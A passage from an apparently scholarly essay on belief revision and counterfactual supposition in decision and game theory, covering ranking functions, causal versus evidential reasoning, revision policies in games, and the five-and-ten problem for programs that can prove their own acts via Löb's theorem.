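The rule copies one that David Lewis proposed for chance. Someone who is certain that a coin has a 1/4 chance of landing heads, and has no other relevant information, should give heads a probability of 1/4. Likewise, someone who is certain that a plate would break if it were dropped, and has no other relevant information, should believe that it breaks given that it is dropped. The rule makes counterfactual distances equal to an ideal agent's conditional ranks, and Huber derives from this that the distances obey the axioms for ranks. He wants such a rule because philosophers' intuitions about counterfactuals conflict. He therefore doesn't defend it by appealing to its plausibility, and says he still has to show that following it helps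 an agent hold true beliefs stably.

The rule doesn't help the agent with the notes. Huber's clearest case for the rule is an agent that has no view on any matter of fact until it accepts a counterfactual, whereas the agent with the notes has firm views about how it behaves with and without the fault. It also isn't certain that it would get $10 if it took the note. It believes this only with firmness 1, because it believes with firmness 1 that it has no fault, and it gives up both beliefs when it conditions on taking the note. If it were certain of the counterfactual, it would have to be certain that it had no fault, and taking the note could no longer count as evidence of one.

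An agent also has to be careful about which counterfactuals it uses to choose. Huber's theory as a whole allows "if A were the case, C would be the case" to be true when A is true and C is false, so an agent that relied on such a conditional could take the $10 and get nothing. He notes that counterfactuals that come from causal models don't allow this, so an agent would do better to choose by those.

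### Whether the explanation is relevant

According to Eva and colleagues, the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists is over which kind of supposition an agent should use to value its options. Evidential decision theorists use the indicative kind, and they have a case for taking the fault into account. The agent can't inspect its circuits, so its own act may be the best evidence it has about them. If there are many machines like it, and its ranks describe them correctly, then most of those that take the $10 have the fault and get nothing, while those that take the $5 get $5.

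Cutting the link can also misrepresent what the agent is able to do. Suppose a safety lock holds a lever in place as long as a power line is live. The lever can go down only if the line is dead, so an engineer can't get a shock by moving it. But if she believes that the line is live and cuts the link from the line to the lever, she will imagine the lever forced down on a live line and expect a shock. She would then leave the lever alone because of a danger that the lock makes impossible.

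Causal decision theorists reply that her act is pushing the lever, and that whether it moves depends partly on the line. If the network has one variable for pushing and another for the lever's position, the formula predicts that she pushes, the lever stays where it is and nothing happens. In the case of the notes, they reply that the agent either has the fault already or doesn't, and that its choice won't change this. If it is sound, it loses $5 by leaving the $10. Most machines that take the $10 are faulty, but only because the sound ones refuse it. Causal decision theorists do take the fault into account. An agent that gave it probability p before considering the act would value the $10 note at (1 − p) × $10, and would take the $5 if p were above 1/2. They deny only that considering the act should raise p.

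Evidential decision theorists need not accept the agent's bad choice. If the agent can observe its own reasoning, it may notice that it is inclined to take the $10 because $10 is more than $5. A sound agent could have the same inclination, and it would not be surprising for a sound agent with that inclination to take the $10. The rank a therefore falls from 3 to 0, and the agent expects $10 when it conditions on the act. How much this helps depends on how well the agent can see why it is inclined to act, and an agent that suspects its circuits are damaged may not trust what it sees.

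### What the causal method needs to know

The formula requires a network, and the agent can't work out the network's arrows from its ranks. Suppose that the $10 note is rigged, so that picking it up would normally cause the fault. The arrow now runs from the act to the fault, but the four worlds can have the same ranks as before. Taking the $10 has rank 1, and given that the agent takes it, the fault has rank 0 and its absence has rank 2, so the two worlds have ranks 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 2 = 3, as in the first table. Because the act no longer has a cause in the network, the formula subtracts 1 from both ranks. The agent expects to get nothing by taking the $10, and this time it is right. So the same ranks support opposite choices, depending on the direction of one arrow.

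Besides the arrows, the agent needs the rank of each variable given every combination of its direct causes, including combinations it disbelieves. In the first case, for example, it had to know that a sound agent that took the $10 could spend it. It must also know which variables it can set. Pearl admits that without this information his rule for "ought" statements yields useless advice, such as telling someone caught without an umbrella under a cloudy sky that they ought to stop the rain. He suggests adding preconditions to the network that an agent must meet, at some loss of utility, before its act has any effect. If the agent acts after observing something, it also needs the penalties for variables that change without a cause.

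These are demanding requirements, but KM update similarly requires an agent to know which worlds are nearest to each world it considers possible. Pearl objects that Stalnaker and Lewis left the choice of nearest worlds too free, because nothing in their theories makes it respect the direction of causation or the order of events in time. A causal network imposes both constraints, and he argues that it is all one has to add to an agent's beliefs.

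The agent could get its network from a designer, from general knowledge about circuits and banknotes, or from watching machines that took the $10 for reasons unconnected with any fault. It can't learn the network from its own past choices, because it has always taken the $5. If it wrongly believes that picking up the $10 causes the fault, it will keep taking the $5, and nothing that results will correct the mistake.

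## What a player expects if she departs from her own strategy

The result of an act often depends on other people, who may have opinions about what the agent will do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations, and game theorists have used, more than anyone else, rules for revising beliefs about acts that nobody expects.

Their standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. One player's payoffs, measured in utility, are:

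| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 5 | 1 |

A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Most game theorists conclude that a rational player defects, although each would get 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated.

### Knowing one's own strategy

Whether a player is rational depends on her beliefs, which the rules of a game don't specify, so game theorists add a model of the game. A strategy is a plan for every move a player may have to make, which in the prisoner's dilemma is a single act. Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the usual model as a set of states, each of which specifies every player's strategy and the states each player considers possible. Such models standardly assume that a player is certain of her own strategy, so if she cooperates, she cooperates in every state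 she considers possible.

Her strategy is rational only if no other strategy would serve her better, but she considers no state possible in which she plays another one. She is in the same position as the agent that was sure it would leave the coin fair. *Translucent Players* (2016) points out that the standard definition of a best response fills this gap by assuming that her beliefs about the other players would stay the same if she switched. On that assumption, a cooperator who expects cooperation would do better by defecting, with a payoff of 5, so cooperating is irrational.

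A player may be wrong about what would happen if she departed from her strategy. Bonanno imagines Ann, who needs hot water and faces two taps whose labels have been swapped. Turning on the tap marked "cold" would give her hot water, but she is not irrational to leave it alone, because she believes the label. A model used to judge players' rationality therefore has to include their beliefs about acts they don't perform.

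### Policies for changing one's mind

Robert Stalnaker proposed adding such beliefs to the description of each player. His *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996) starts from the premise that anyone who deliberates has to consider situations she knows will never arise. He gives each player a plausibility order over the states in addition to her present beliefs, and combines this order with probabilities in a way that amounts to the lexicographic systems of Blume and colleagues. A player's type, meaning everything the model records about her state of mind, then includes how she would revise her beliefs if something surprised her.

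Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole claim in a well-known textbook that events of probability 0 are irrelevant in a one-person decision, whereas in a game it matters what would happen if a player played differently. Stalnaker replies, in a note to *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, that any such difference is an accident of how the two theories are formulated. Pruss's coin example supports him, since only one person is choosing in it.

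Stalnaker also distinguishes causal from evidential connections between players' choices. The players choose independently, so if Alice had chosen differently, Bob's choice would have been the same. But her choice may still be evidence about his. Suppose Alice and Bob had the same teacher. Carol, who is playing against both, may reasonably become more confident that Bob will cooperate when she learns that Alice did. Some theories of games with three or more players forbid such inferences, and Stalnaker thinks only a confusion of causes with evidence could justify a general ban.

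The distinction matters when a player faces her identical twin. Suppose she thinks the twin's choice will match hers with probability m, whichever choice she makes. If she treats her own act as evidence, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m, so she cooperates if m is above 5/7. If she considers only what her act would cause, she gives the twin's cooperation a fixed probability q. Defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) and cooperating is worth 3q, so defecting is better by 1 + q.

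Bonanno asks whether the belief "if I defect, the other player will defect" is irrational. He defines a choice as rational if it is optimal given the person's preferences and beliefs. By that definition, the people who sold their homes in 2011 because a preacher had announced the end of the world acted rationally. Anyone who wants to call them irrational has to criticize their beliefs. The principles of belief revision provide no grounds for this, because they leave the content of a person's beliefs open. Critics therefore need a further condition, which Bonanno spells out. When a player supposes that she plays any other strategy, she must consider possible exactly the same choices by her opponent as before. He cites Stalnaker among those who take this independence to be part of what a game with simultaneous choices is.

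### When the other player might notice

The condition suits players who have no contact. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, drop it for players who can partly see through each other. In their example, two firms must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a large penalty p. Each firm has to discuss its plan with its board, and the plan may leak. If a firm thinks a plan to sue would leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would then sue too, it does better not to sue whenever pε is greater than r. With a reward of $1 million and a penalty of $50 million, it does better not to sue if it thinks the chance of a leak is above 2%.

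Halpern and Pass use a selection function, an idea taken from Stalnaker's and Lewis's work on counterfactuals, to represent a player's beliefs about what would happen if she switched strategies. For each state, each player and each strategy she could switch to, the function returns the closest state in which she plays that strategy. To value a switch, the player applies Lewis's imaging, which moves each state's probability to the closest state in which she plays the new strategy. Her present strategy is rational if no switch has a higher expected payoff.

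A player in the prisoner's dilemma intends to cooperate and is sure that the other player intends to as well. She thinks that if she switched to defecting, the other player would notice with probability α and, on noticing, would defect too. The function returns only one state for each state, so each state has to specify whether the other player would notice.

| State she considers possible | Probability | Closest state in which she defects | Her payoff there |
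|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate, and the other would not notice a switch | 1 − α | She defects and the other cooperates | 5 |
| Both cooperate, and the other would notice a switch | α | Both defect | 1 |

Switching is worth 5(1 − α) + α = 5 − 4α, and staying is worth 3. Staying is therefore rational when 3 ≥ 5 − 4α, that is, when α is at least 1/2.

If she is less sure that the other player will cooperate, she needs a higher α to cooperate herself. Suppose she thinks the other will cooperate with probability q, and that a defector would defect whatever she did. Cooperating is then worth 3q and switching is worth q(5 − 4α) + (1 − q), so she should cooperate only if α is at least 1/4 + 1/(4q). For q = 1/2 the threshold is 3/4, and if q is below 1/3, even certain detection isn't enough.

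Mutual defection can be just as stable. Suppose a player intends to defect and expects the other to defect, but thinks that if she switched to cooperating, the other would notice with probability β and then cooperate too. Her expected payoff is 3β if she switches and 1 if she doesn't, so she should keep defecting if β is at most 1/3. Two pairs of players who all think α is 0.6 and β is 0.2 can therefore rationally act differently, with one pair cooperating because they expect cooperation and the other defecting because they expect defection.

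The selection function also keeps a player from reasoning like the agent that took its own surprising act as a sign of a fault. Halpern and Pass imagine a player in a conservative frame of mind who considers a reckless strategy. If she played it, she would be in a reckless frame of mind and might judge the prospects differently, but in their model she values the strategy by her current probabilities. She must believe that the other players would be rational if she switched, but she need not believe this of herself.

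Halpern and Pass give three reasons for not writing the leaks into the rules of the game and returning to the usual theory. The rules would need a probability for every possible leak. Players could respond to leaks, then to leaks about those responses, and so on without end. And it would be unclear what it means to intend an act one may still revise. Their selection function avoids these complications, but it takes as given how the other players would respond.

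### What rationality alone excludes

Halpern and Pass then ask which strategies the players can use if each player is rational, believes that the others would be rational even if she switched strategies, believes that the others believe this too, and so on. The answer depends on the selection function. If one player's switch never changes the others' strategies or beliefs, the players can use exactly the strategies that game theorists call rationalizable. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only rationalizable strategy is to defect.

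If the selection function can be anything, far more strategies survive. The players can exclude a strategy only if it is minimax dominated, meaning that its best payoff is lower than the worst payoff of some other strategy. Cooperating survives because it can bring 3, while defecting may bring only 1. To justify cooperating, a player need only believe that the other will cooperate if she does and defect if she doesn't.

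The test does exclude strategies in some games. In one example, two players each name a whole number from 1 to k. Both receive the smaller number, and whoever named the larger one gets 0.5 more. A player who says 1 gets 1, and any other number brings at least 1.5, so neither player says 1. Once both have excluded 1, saying 2 brings at most 2 and anything higher brings at least 2.5. The argument continues until only k is left.

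But in the prisoner's dilemma, even unlimited mutual belief in rationality is compatible with both cooperating and defecting. Whether a player should cooperate depends on α, which she has to get from what she knows about leaks, facial expressions or the other player's habits.

### Explaining a surprising move

When players move in turn and see each other's moves, a player who departs from her strategy gives the other new information, and she has to consider how the other will interpret it. Perea's *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction* (2004) gives an example with two players, here called Alice and Bob.

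1. Alice chooses a, which ends the game with outcome A, or b.
2. After b, Bob chooses c, which ends the game with outcome B, or d.
3. After d, Alice chooses e, which leads to outcome C, or f, which leads to outcome D.

Alice ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, C, A, D, B. Bob ranks them D, B, C, A. Backward induction solves the game from the end. At the last move Alice would choose e, because she prefers C to D. Bob would therefore choose c, because he prefers B to C, which he would get by choosing d. Alice therefore chooses a, because she prefers A to B, which she would get by choosing b.

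Bob expects a. If he sees b, he knows that one of his beliefs about Alice was wrong, and his reply depends on which one he gives up. *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games* (Bonanno 2018) quotes a passage in which Stalnaker says that some game theorists confused two questions here. Bob may believe that Alice would choose well at her second move if she had one. That belief concerns her dispositions, and the "if" is causal. What Bob would believe about her if he learned that he had been wrong about her first move depends on his policy for revising beliefs, and his current beliefs about her rationality do not determine it.

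The confusion explains a dispute over whether common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction. Robert Aumann proved that it does, and Stalnaker proved that it doesn't. Both assume that each player would be rational at any point the game might reach. *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern 2016) argues that they interpret "if the player were to reach this point" differently, and that each theorem is true on its own interpretation. Stalnaker objected that Aumann's definition contained a "strong and implausible belief revision policy".

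Bob could explain the surprising b in several ways:

| Bob's explanation of b | What he expects Alice to do at her last move | His best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Her hand slipped | e | c |
| She expected him to choose d | e | c |
| Her ranking is really C, D, B, A | e | c |
| Her ranking is really D, C, B, A | f | d |

Trembling-hand theories treat unexpected moves as slips. Perea instead requires players to believe at every point that their opponents are carrying out an optimal strategy, which rules out slips. He then asks which of the remaining explanations changes Bob's beliefs least.

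The second explanation requires more changes than it seems to, because if Bob now thinks that Alice expected d, he must also change his mind about what she believed about his preferences or beliefs to explain why she expected it. A change in her ranking explains b by itself. Perea therefore lets players revise only their beliefs about preferences, and measures the change by counting the pairs of outcomes whose order is reversed. The ranking D, C, B, A reverses three pairs of Alice's original ranking, and C, D, B, A reverses two. Two is the minimum, because Bob needs B to come above A, and since D originally lay between them, at least one pair involving D must change as well. No ranking that reverses only two pairs moves D above C, so Bob still expects e and chooses c.

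Perea proves that in any game where players move one at a time, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between outcomes, common belief in these principles leaves each player with exactly one optimal strategy, the one that backward induction selects. The result is weaker if players only have to update their probabilities by the usual rule wherever it applies. Bob may then choose d, and Alice may choose b in the hope of C if she expects him to choose d.

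The theorem depends on treating all pairs of outcomes alike, as Perea acknowledges. Suppose that A and C are sums of money and B and D are holidays. If Alice turns out to prefer holiday B to the money in A, Bob may well infer that she also prefers holiday D to the money in C. Then the preference order D, C, B, A is the smaller change, and Bob chooses d. If Alice foresees this, she chooses b and then e, and gets her favourite outcome because Bob has misread her. The rules and both players' preferences are the same as before, so the value of departing from a has changed only because Bob's policy has.

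Part of the difficulty is that Alice moves twice, so Bob can learn something about her second move from her first. *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim 2022) examines players who can learn about an opponent from that opponent's earlier moves but not from another opponent's. Only the backward induction strategies survive if each player moves only once and no payoffs tie in a way that matters, but other outcomes may survive too if players move more than once.

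### Strong belief in rationality

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) use a different policy in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*. A player strongly believes something if she believes it at the start of the game and keeps believing it as long as the moves she sees are consistent with it. A player who strongly believes that her opponent is rational will look for a purpose behind any unexpected move. Game theorists call this forward induction, because it uses past moves to predict later ones. Battigalli and Siniscalchi give each player a conditional probability system, so her beliefs are defined even after a move to which she had given probability 0.

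Suppose Alice can stay at home, which is worth 2 to her, or go into town. Bob will be in town and will know whether she has come, but they can't discuss where to go. If both go to the jazz club, Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If both go to the opera, Alice gets 1 and Bob gets 3. If they go to different places, both get 0. Bob believes that Alice will stay at home because she expects him to go to the opera. Then he learns that she is in town.

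If he strongly believes that Alice is rational, he reasons that she would not go into town for the opera, which could bring her at most 1, when she could have had 2 at home. He concludes that she is going to the jazz club in the hope of getting 3, and he goes there too, since 1 is better than 0. If Alice can foresee this, going into town is worth 3 to her, so she goes.

Perea's theorem doesn't cover this game, because Alice and Bob choose where to go at the same time, but Bob could still follow Perea's method. He would keep his belief that Alice expects him at the opera and revise his opinion of her preferences. He need only reverse her ranking of one pair of outcomes, so that she would rather be at the opera with him than at home. He then expects her at the opera and goes there. If Alice foresees this, she stays at home. Under both policies Bob believes that Alice is rational, but they differ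 in whether he changes his mind about what she expects or about what she likes.

Whether a move is consistent with rationality also depends on which states of mind the model contains. If the model had no state in which Alice hoped to meet Bob at the jazz club, her arrival in town would be inconsistent with her rationality, and strong belief would give Bob no further guidance. Battigalli and Siniscalchi therefore concentrate on models that include every coherent set of beliefs a player might hold about the others.

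The two policies often lead to the same play. In Perea's game, if Bob strongly believes in Alice's rationality and knows her preferences, he concludes from b that she expected him to choose d and then meant to choose e, so he chooses c, as before. Battigalli and Siniscalchi note that a full version of this reasoning, in which players assume each other to be as strategically sophisticated as their moves allow, yields the backward induction outcome in nearly all games of this kind.

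They don't claim to have found the right version of forward induction. The economist Debra Holt, who used numerical methods to study rational belief revision in games, concluded that the players' method of revision generally determines which of several possible equilibria they reach. Stalnaker (1998) goes further in *Belief revision in games*, arguing that common knowledge of rationality can't justify any substantive constraint on how players revise their beliefs, though he grants that a principle of finding reasons for surprising moves may suit some situations. If he is right, Alice can't work out what going into town is worth from the payoffs and Bob's rationality alone, because she also needs to know something about how Bob revises his beliefs.

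### Models without counterfactual beliefs

Bonanno (2018) tries to do without revision policies. In his models a state specifies only the moves that the players actually make. At each point the play reaches, the player whose turn it is has a belief about what will follow each of her available acts. She holds these beliefs while she is still deliberating and hasn't settled on an act, so none of her acts contradicts what she believes. A model of this kind for Perea's game needs four states.

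| State | Moves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | a | A |
| s2 | b, c | B |
| s3 | b, d, e | C |
| s4 | b, d, f | D |

At the start Alice considers s1 and s2 possible. She thinks that a leads to A and that b leads to B, so she chooses a. If play reaches Bob, he considers s2 and s3 possible and chooses c. If it reaches Alice again, she considers s3 and s4 possible and chooses e. Nobody has to revise any beliefs, because the model doesn't record what Bob believed before he saw b.

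Bonanno counts a player as irrational only if she believes that some other act would certainly have brought her more. Even with this weak standard, he recovers two central ideas of game theory, Nash equilibrium and backward induction. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies such that no player could gain by changing only her own. If no player moves twice, the players reach the outcome of a Nash equilibrium whenever each is rational, has no false beliefs and has no doubt about what would follow each of her acts. For the backward induction outcome, the first player must also believe that the next player would meet these conditions whatever the first player did, and that the next player believes the same of whoever follows, and so on.

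In s1, Alice believes that Bob would choose c if she chose b. This simpler model doesn't determine whether she is right, because she chooses a. To determine that, it would need a closest state in which she chooses b, as in Halpern and Pass's models. Bonanno sees little value in adding one, since a player's rationality depends on what she believes, even when it is false. He also accepts that his models explain only the moves the players make and can't provide a foundation for full strategies, which include moves at points the play never reaches.

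The models also leave out how Bob would explain b. On the evening out, Alice's belief about what Bob would do if she went into town would be an input, like the separate suppositional function that Pruss considered for each act. To work out whether Alice ought to expect jazz or opera, a theorist would have to return to Bob's policy for surprises.

Bonanno's definition requires the player to consider it possible that she will take any of the acts open to her. So it can't describe a player who has ruled out an act, including one who is already sure what she will do.

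## Acts the agent has proved it will not perform

Bob can make sense of a surprising move by Alice because he still recognises possibilities in which she makes it. But a computer program that can read its own code may be able to prove what it will do. Once it has, no possibility it recognises includes any other act.

### Where both tools stop

The impossible proposition has rank ∞. If the agent has ruled out taking the $10, then "I take the $10" has rank ∞, and so does "I take the $10 and get $10". The conditional rank of getting $10 given taking it would be ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The agent also couldn't learn that it had been wrong. If it found the $10 note in its hand, it couldn't conditionalize on this, because conditionalization is defined only for propositions of finite rank.

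AGM revision gives a useless answer. The success postulate requires the agent to believe A, and closure requires it to believe everything that follows from A. The consistency postulate does not apply when A is itself inconsistent, so K∗A contains every sentence. By the Ramsey test, the agent accepts both "if I take the $10, I get $10" and "if I take the $10, I get nothing", as it did with the material conditional.

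Several writers stipulate what an agent believes conditional on a proposition of rank ∞. In *Ranking Functions and Rankings on Languages*, Huber gives every consistent proposition rank 0 in this case. The agent then believes only logical truths, so it does not even believe that it takes the $10 on the supposition that it takes the $10. Under Goldszmidt and Pearl's convention, the agent instead believes everything. In a note in *Ordinal Conditional Functions*, Spohn prefers a state in which the agent believes the new information and nothing beyond it, but he still calls this an epistemic collapse.

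None of these conventions helps an agent choose. Under Huber's, every outcome of taking the $10 has rank 0. A cautious agent, which values an act by the worst outcome it doesn't disbelieve, takes the $5, and an adventurous one takes the $10. Each would make the same choice whether the $10 note was genuine or forged, because the expectation, though defined, doesn't depend on what the act would do.

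### How a program rules out its own act

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure will take exactly one act, so every other act has probability zero in a sufficiently accurate description of the situation. To evaluate the other acts, we have to imagine a deterministic part of the world doing something it doesn't do. They thought at the time that there was no satisfactory theory of how to do this.

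Suppose the agent is certain that it runs a program p and that nothing will interfere with it. The output of p on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the product of 7 and 8, so it is the same in every possible world. If p returns "take the $5", there is no world in which the agent runs p without interference and takes the $10.

Both ranking theory and Grove's model of AGM assume that the agent sees this at once. They treat a proposition as a set of worlds, and "p returns 'take the $5'" is true in every world, as is "2 + 2 = 4". The two sentences therefore express the same proposition, and the agent can't believe one and doubt the other. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. *Ordinal Conditional Functions* acknowledges that consistency and closure may seem to demand an "unattainable logical perfection". Spohn replies that the perfection comes in earlier, with the decision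 to treat belief as an attitude to propositions. He suggests that theorists who want to remove the idealisation should study people's imperfect grasp of what sentences mean instead of dividing the objects of belief more finely.

An omniscient agent that knows its program has therefore ruled out the $10, or the $5, before it starts to deliberate. A real program has to run to find out what it does, so it starts without knowing its act. *Embedded Agency* argues that the difficulty remains, because an agent without logical omniscience may still come to know its act while deciding.

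### A proof that makes itself true

The example in *Embedded Agency* involves two programs. One represents the world and pays out whichever note the agent takes. The other is the agent, which knows both programs and spends some time searching for proofs of sentences of this form:

"If the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets y."

Here x and y may be $0, $5 or $10. If the agent finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search lasts long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though the obvious values are x = $5 and y = $10.

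The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the sentence with x = $5 and y = $0.

1. Suppose that P is provable and that the agent searches long enough to find the proof.
2. The agent finds that $5 is more than $0, so it takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
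4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as a material conditional.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning only follows two short programs, and the proof system can carry it out too. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid. The agent's belief that "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and it doesn't take the $10 because it believes this. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious and point out that the agent can't correct the mistake by thinking for longer. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the program to the rule "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". This is clearly a bad rule, because a proof that the agent will do something is no reason to do it.

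Löb's theorem may seem too strong to be true, but its proof is short. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists what it needs, which is a sentence that refers to itself and three conditions on provability:

- Whatever the system proves, it also proves to be provable.
- The system proves that if "X implies Y" and X are both provable, so is Y.
- The system proves that if X is provable, then it is provable that X is provable.

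Let S be a sentence equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose that S is provable. Then, by the third condition, it is provable that S is provable, and by the second, combining this with S shows that P is provable. So the system proves "if S is provable, then P is provable". By assumption it also proves "if P is provable, then P", and so it proves "if S is provable, then P". This is equivalent to S, so the system proves S. By the first condition it then proves that S is provable, and therefore it proves P.

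Standard logics of belief impose the three conditions that Löb's theorem requires, and many add the axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, if an agent can form self-referring sentences and believes "if I believe P, then P is true", it must also believe P. "I don't believe a contradiction" amounts to "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", so an agent that believes the axiom must believe the contradiction. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this problem.

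Limited time alone doesn't protect real programs from self-fulfilling proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies a bounded version to a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it finds a proof of length at most k that its opponent will cooperate. When the program faces a copy of itself and k is large enough, each copy finds such a proof, and both cooperate. Here too, finding the proof makes its conclusion true, but the players get the better outcome.

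Perhaps the agent loses the $10 only because its rule treats the notes differently. It could instead search for any proof that assigns a payoff to each act, shortest proofs first, and take the better act. In the simple example, it would then take the $10. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how this can fail. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever act one's earlier self would have committed to.) In its example, one act pays 5 and the other pays 10, but the world program does a long computation before it pays the 10. A non-spurious proof has to work through that computation. A spurious proof may be much shorter, because it shows that the agent never reaches that branch and so can skip the computation. If the long branch paid 0, the agent might choose correctly, but because of a spurious proof.

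### A cent that the agent both gets and loses

The loaded coin raises a similar problem if the agent is rational by nature. In the discussion under Pruss's example, the one-cent bonus for being essentially rational makes loading the coin worth $2.01 if the agent holds its own nature fixed and $2.00 if it infers its nature from the act.

Conflicts of this kind are normal in belief revision. Sophia had to give up either her trust in forecasts or her belief about Wednesday's weather, and she kept the one she held more firmly. The agent with the coin can't give up either of its beliefs, because it recognises no world in which it lacks its rational nature and none in which an agent with that nature loads the coin.

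One cent doesn't affect the choice, but the same discussion includes a case with a $10 bonus for not being essentially perfectly rational. If the agent holds its nature fixed, loading the coin is still worth $2. If it infers its nature from the act, loading is worth $12, which is more than the $3 from leaving the coin fair. But then loading would be the rational act, so it would no longer show that the agent was irrational, and without the bonus it would be worth $2 again.

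The one-cent bonus is meant as an objection to every formal device for supposing an act, including Pearl's method of cutting the arrows that lead to it, because that would force a variable to take a value it can't have. With ranks, Pearl's method still produces a number if the agent leaves the act's term out of the sum that gives each world its rank. Subtracting the rank of the act given its causes, as his formula does, would again give ∞ − ∞. Suppose arrows run from the program to the act and from the act to the money, and that getting nothing would be surprising to degree 1 if the agent took the $10. Without the infinite term, the worlds where it takes the $10 have ranks 0 and 1, so it expects $10 and takes the note.

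The network also determines whether the value of loading the coin includes the extra cent. The value is $2.01 if the arrow to the bonus comes from the agent's nature, and $2.00 if it comes from the act.

Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description wouldn't represent an act as a single variable, because the act arises from many transistors. If some acts take more computation than others and the agent might overheat, a network that leaves out the transistors may not include that risk. They also describe a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Cutting the arrow to one agent's act doesn't change the other's act, so the method involves cases in which one program returns two different results. The answer is defined, but the agent reaches it by imagining something impossible without deciding what else would be different.

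### Keeping every act possible

In 2019, *Embedded Agency* still listed as an open problem how an agent should reason about taking one act when it can prove that it will take another. Most accounts of counterfactuals don't cover logical impossibilities. One response is to ensure that the agent never rules out an act.

Spohn reserves the maximal grade of disbelief for the contradiction because, under his rules, a proposition with that grade could never rationally lose it. *Ordinal Conditional Functions* contrasts this with Isaac Levi's approach, which gives the maximal grade to everything incompatible with what a person takes as known and therefore has trouble stating how such knowledge can change. Spohn's restriction keeps every act that occurs in at least one world below the maximal grade. An act that occurs in no world still gets that grade, so the agent also has to recognise worlds where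 it runs some program other than p. To suppose that it takes the $10, the agent then has to suppose that it is a different program and work out what else would be different. For example, it would lose Pruss's cent.

Scott Garrabrant and Vladimir Nesov discuss a "chicken rule" for proof-searching agents in the comments on *Decision Theory*, by Demski and Garrabrant (2018). If an agent following this rule proves that it will take one act, it takes another. In five-and-ten, this blocks the Löb argument at step 2. The world program pays $10 to an agent that takes the $10, so P can be true only if the agent doesn't take it. An agent that had proved P could therefore prove that it would leave the $10, and the rule would make it take the $10. P would then be false, so the proof system can no longer show that P is true if it is provable.

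If the system proves only truths, the agent never has to carry out the threat, because no proof about its act exists. Garrabrant adds that, given enough time, the agent proves that the $5 note brings $5 and the $10 note brings $10. This requires the agent to draw every consequence of what it proves. He describes a prover that misses "I take 5" but finds "I take 5 and 1+1=2", which could restart the loop. The rule works by keeping the agent ignorant of its own act, so it doesn't help an agent that has learned its act in some other way.

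An agent can also keep every act possible by occasionally choosing at random, or by consulting the imaginary devices described in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*.

A commenter on Demski and Garrabrant's post tried to solve the problem with infinitesimal probabilities. The agent takes the $10 with probability q, which must always be above 0 and below 1, and looks for a proof of how its expected payoff depends on q. A spurious proof would give the payoff as 5 − 5q, so the agent would make q infinitesimal. But its expected payoff would then be 5 + 5q, slightly more than $5, so the proof's conclusion would be false even when the agent acted on it.

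Garrabrant replied with a case in which the agent has an exact copy, and both get nothing unless they take the same note. Since the two programs are the same, the agent can prove that its payoff is 5 + 5q. If it can also prove by Löb's theorem that the copy takes the $5, it can prove that its payoff is 5 − 5q. Because these results conflict, the agent falls back on the $5. The copy does the same, so the conclusion of the spurious proof is true. The commenter answered that each copy has its own tiny chance of deviating, so neither can prove that they will act alike.

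### Ranking sentences

People have firm opinions about sentences without having considered all the possible worlds. Huber strongly disbelieves that one can buy a bottle of Schilcher, an Austrian wine, for less than a euro, though he says he lacks the vocabulary to list all the possibilities. His paper on rankings on languages therefore assigns ranks directly to sentences. The axioms for propositions carry over, with the added rule that logically equivalent sentences have the same rank.

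Under the added rule, the agent is still logically omniscient, but it has to know only what follows by logic from the sentences themselves, and the axioms of arithmetic are sentences like any others. "I run p" and "I take the $10" contradict each other only when combined with some axioms and the belief that the hardware works. The agent can therefore give "I take the $10" a finite rank, as long as it is less than certain of at least one premise in the proof that it takes the $5.

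The ranks also set a minimum firmness for the proof's conclusion. If the agent takes the $10, at least one premise is false, so the rank of taking the $10 is at least as high as the firmness of the weakest premise. Suppose the agent trusts its hardware with firmness 2, its reading of its own program with firmness 4 and arithmetic with firmness 20. Taking the $10 then has a rank of at least 2. If the rank is exactly 2, the agent believes, on the supposition that it takes the $10, that its hardware has failed. The same fault explained the act in the earlier case, and the agent may again expect a bad result because it thinks it is damaged.

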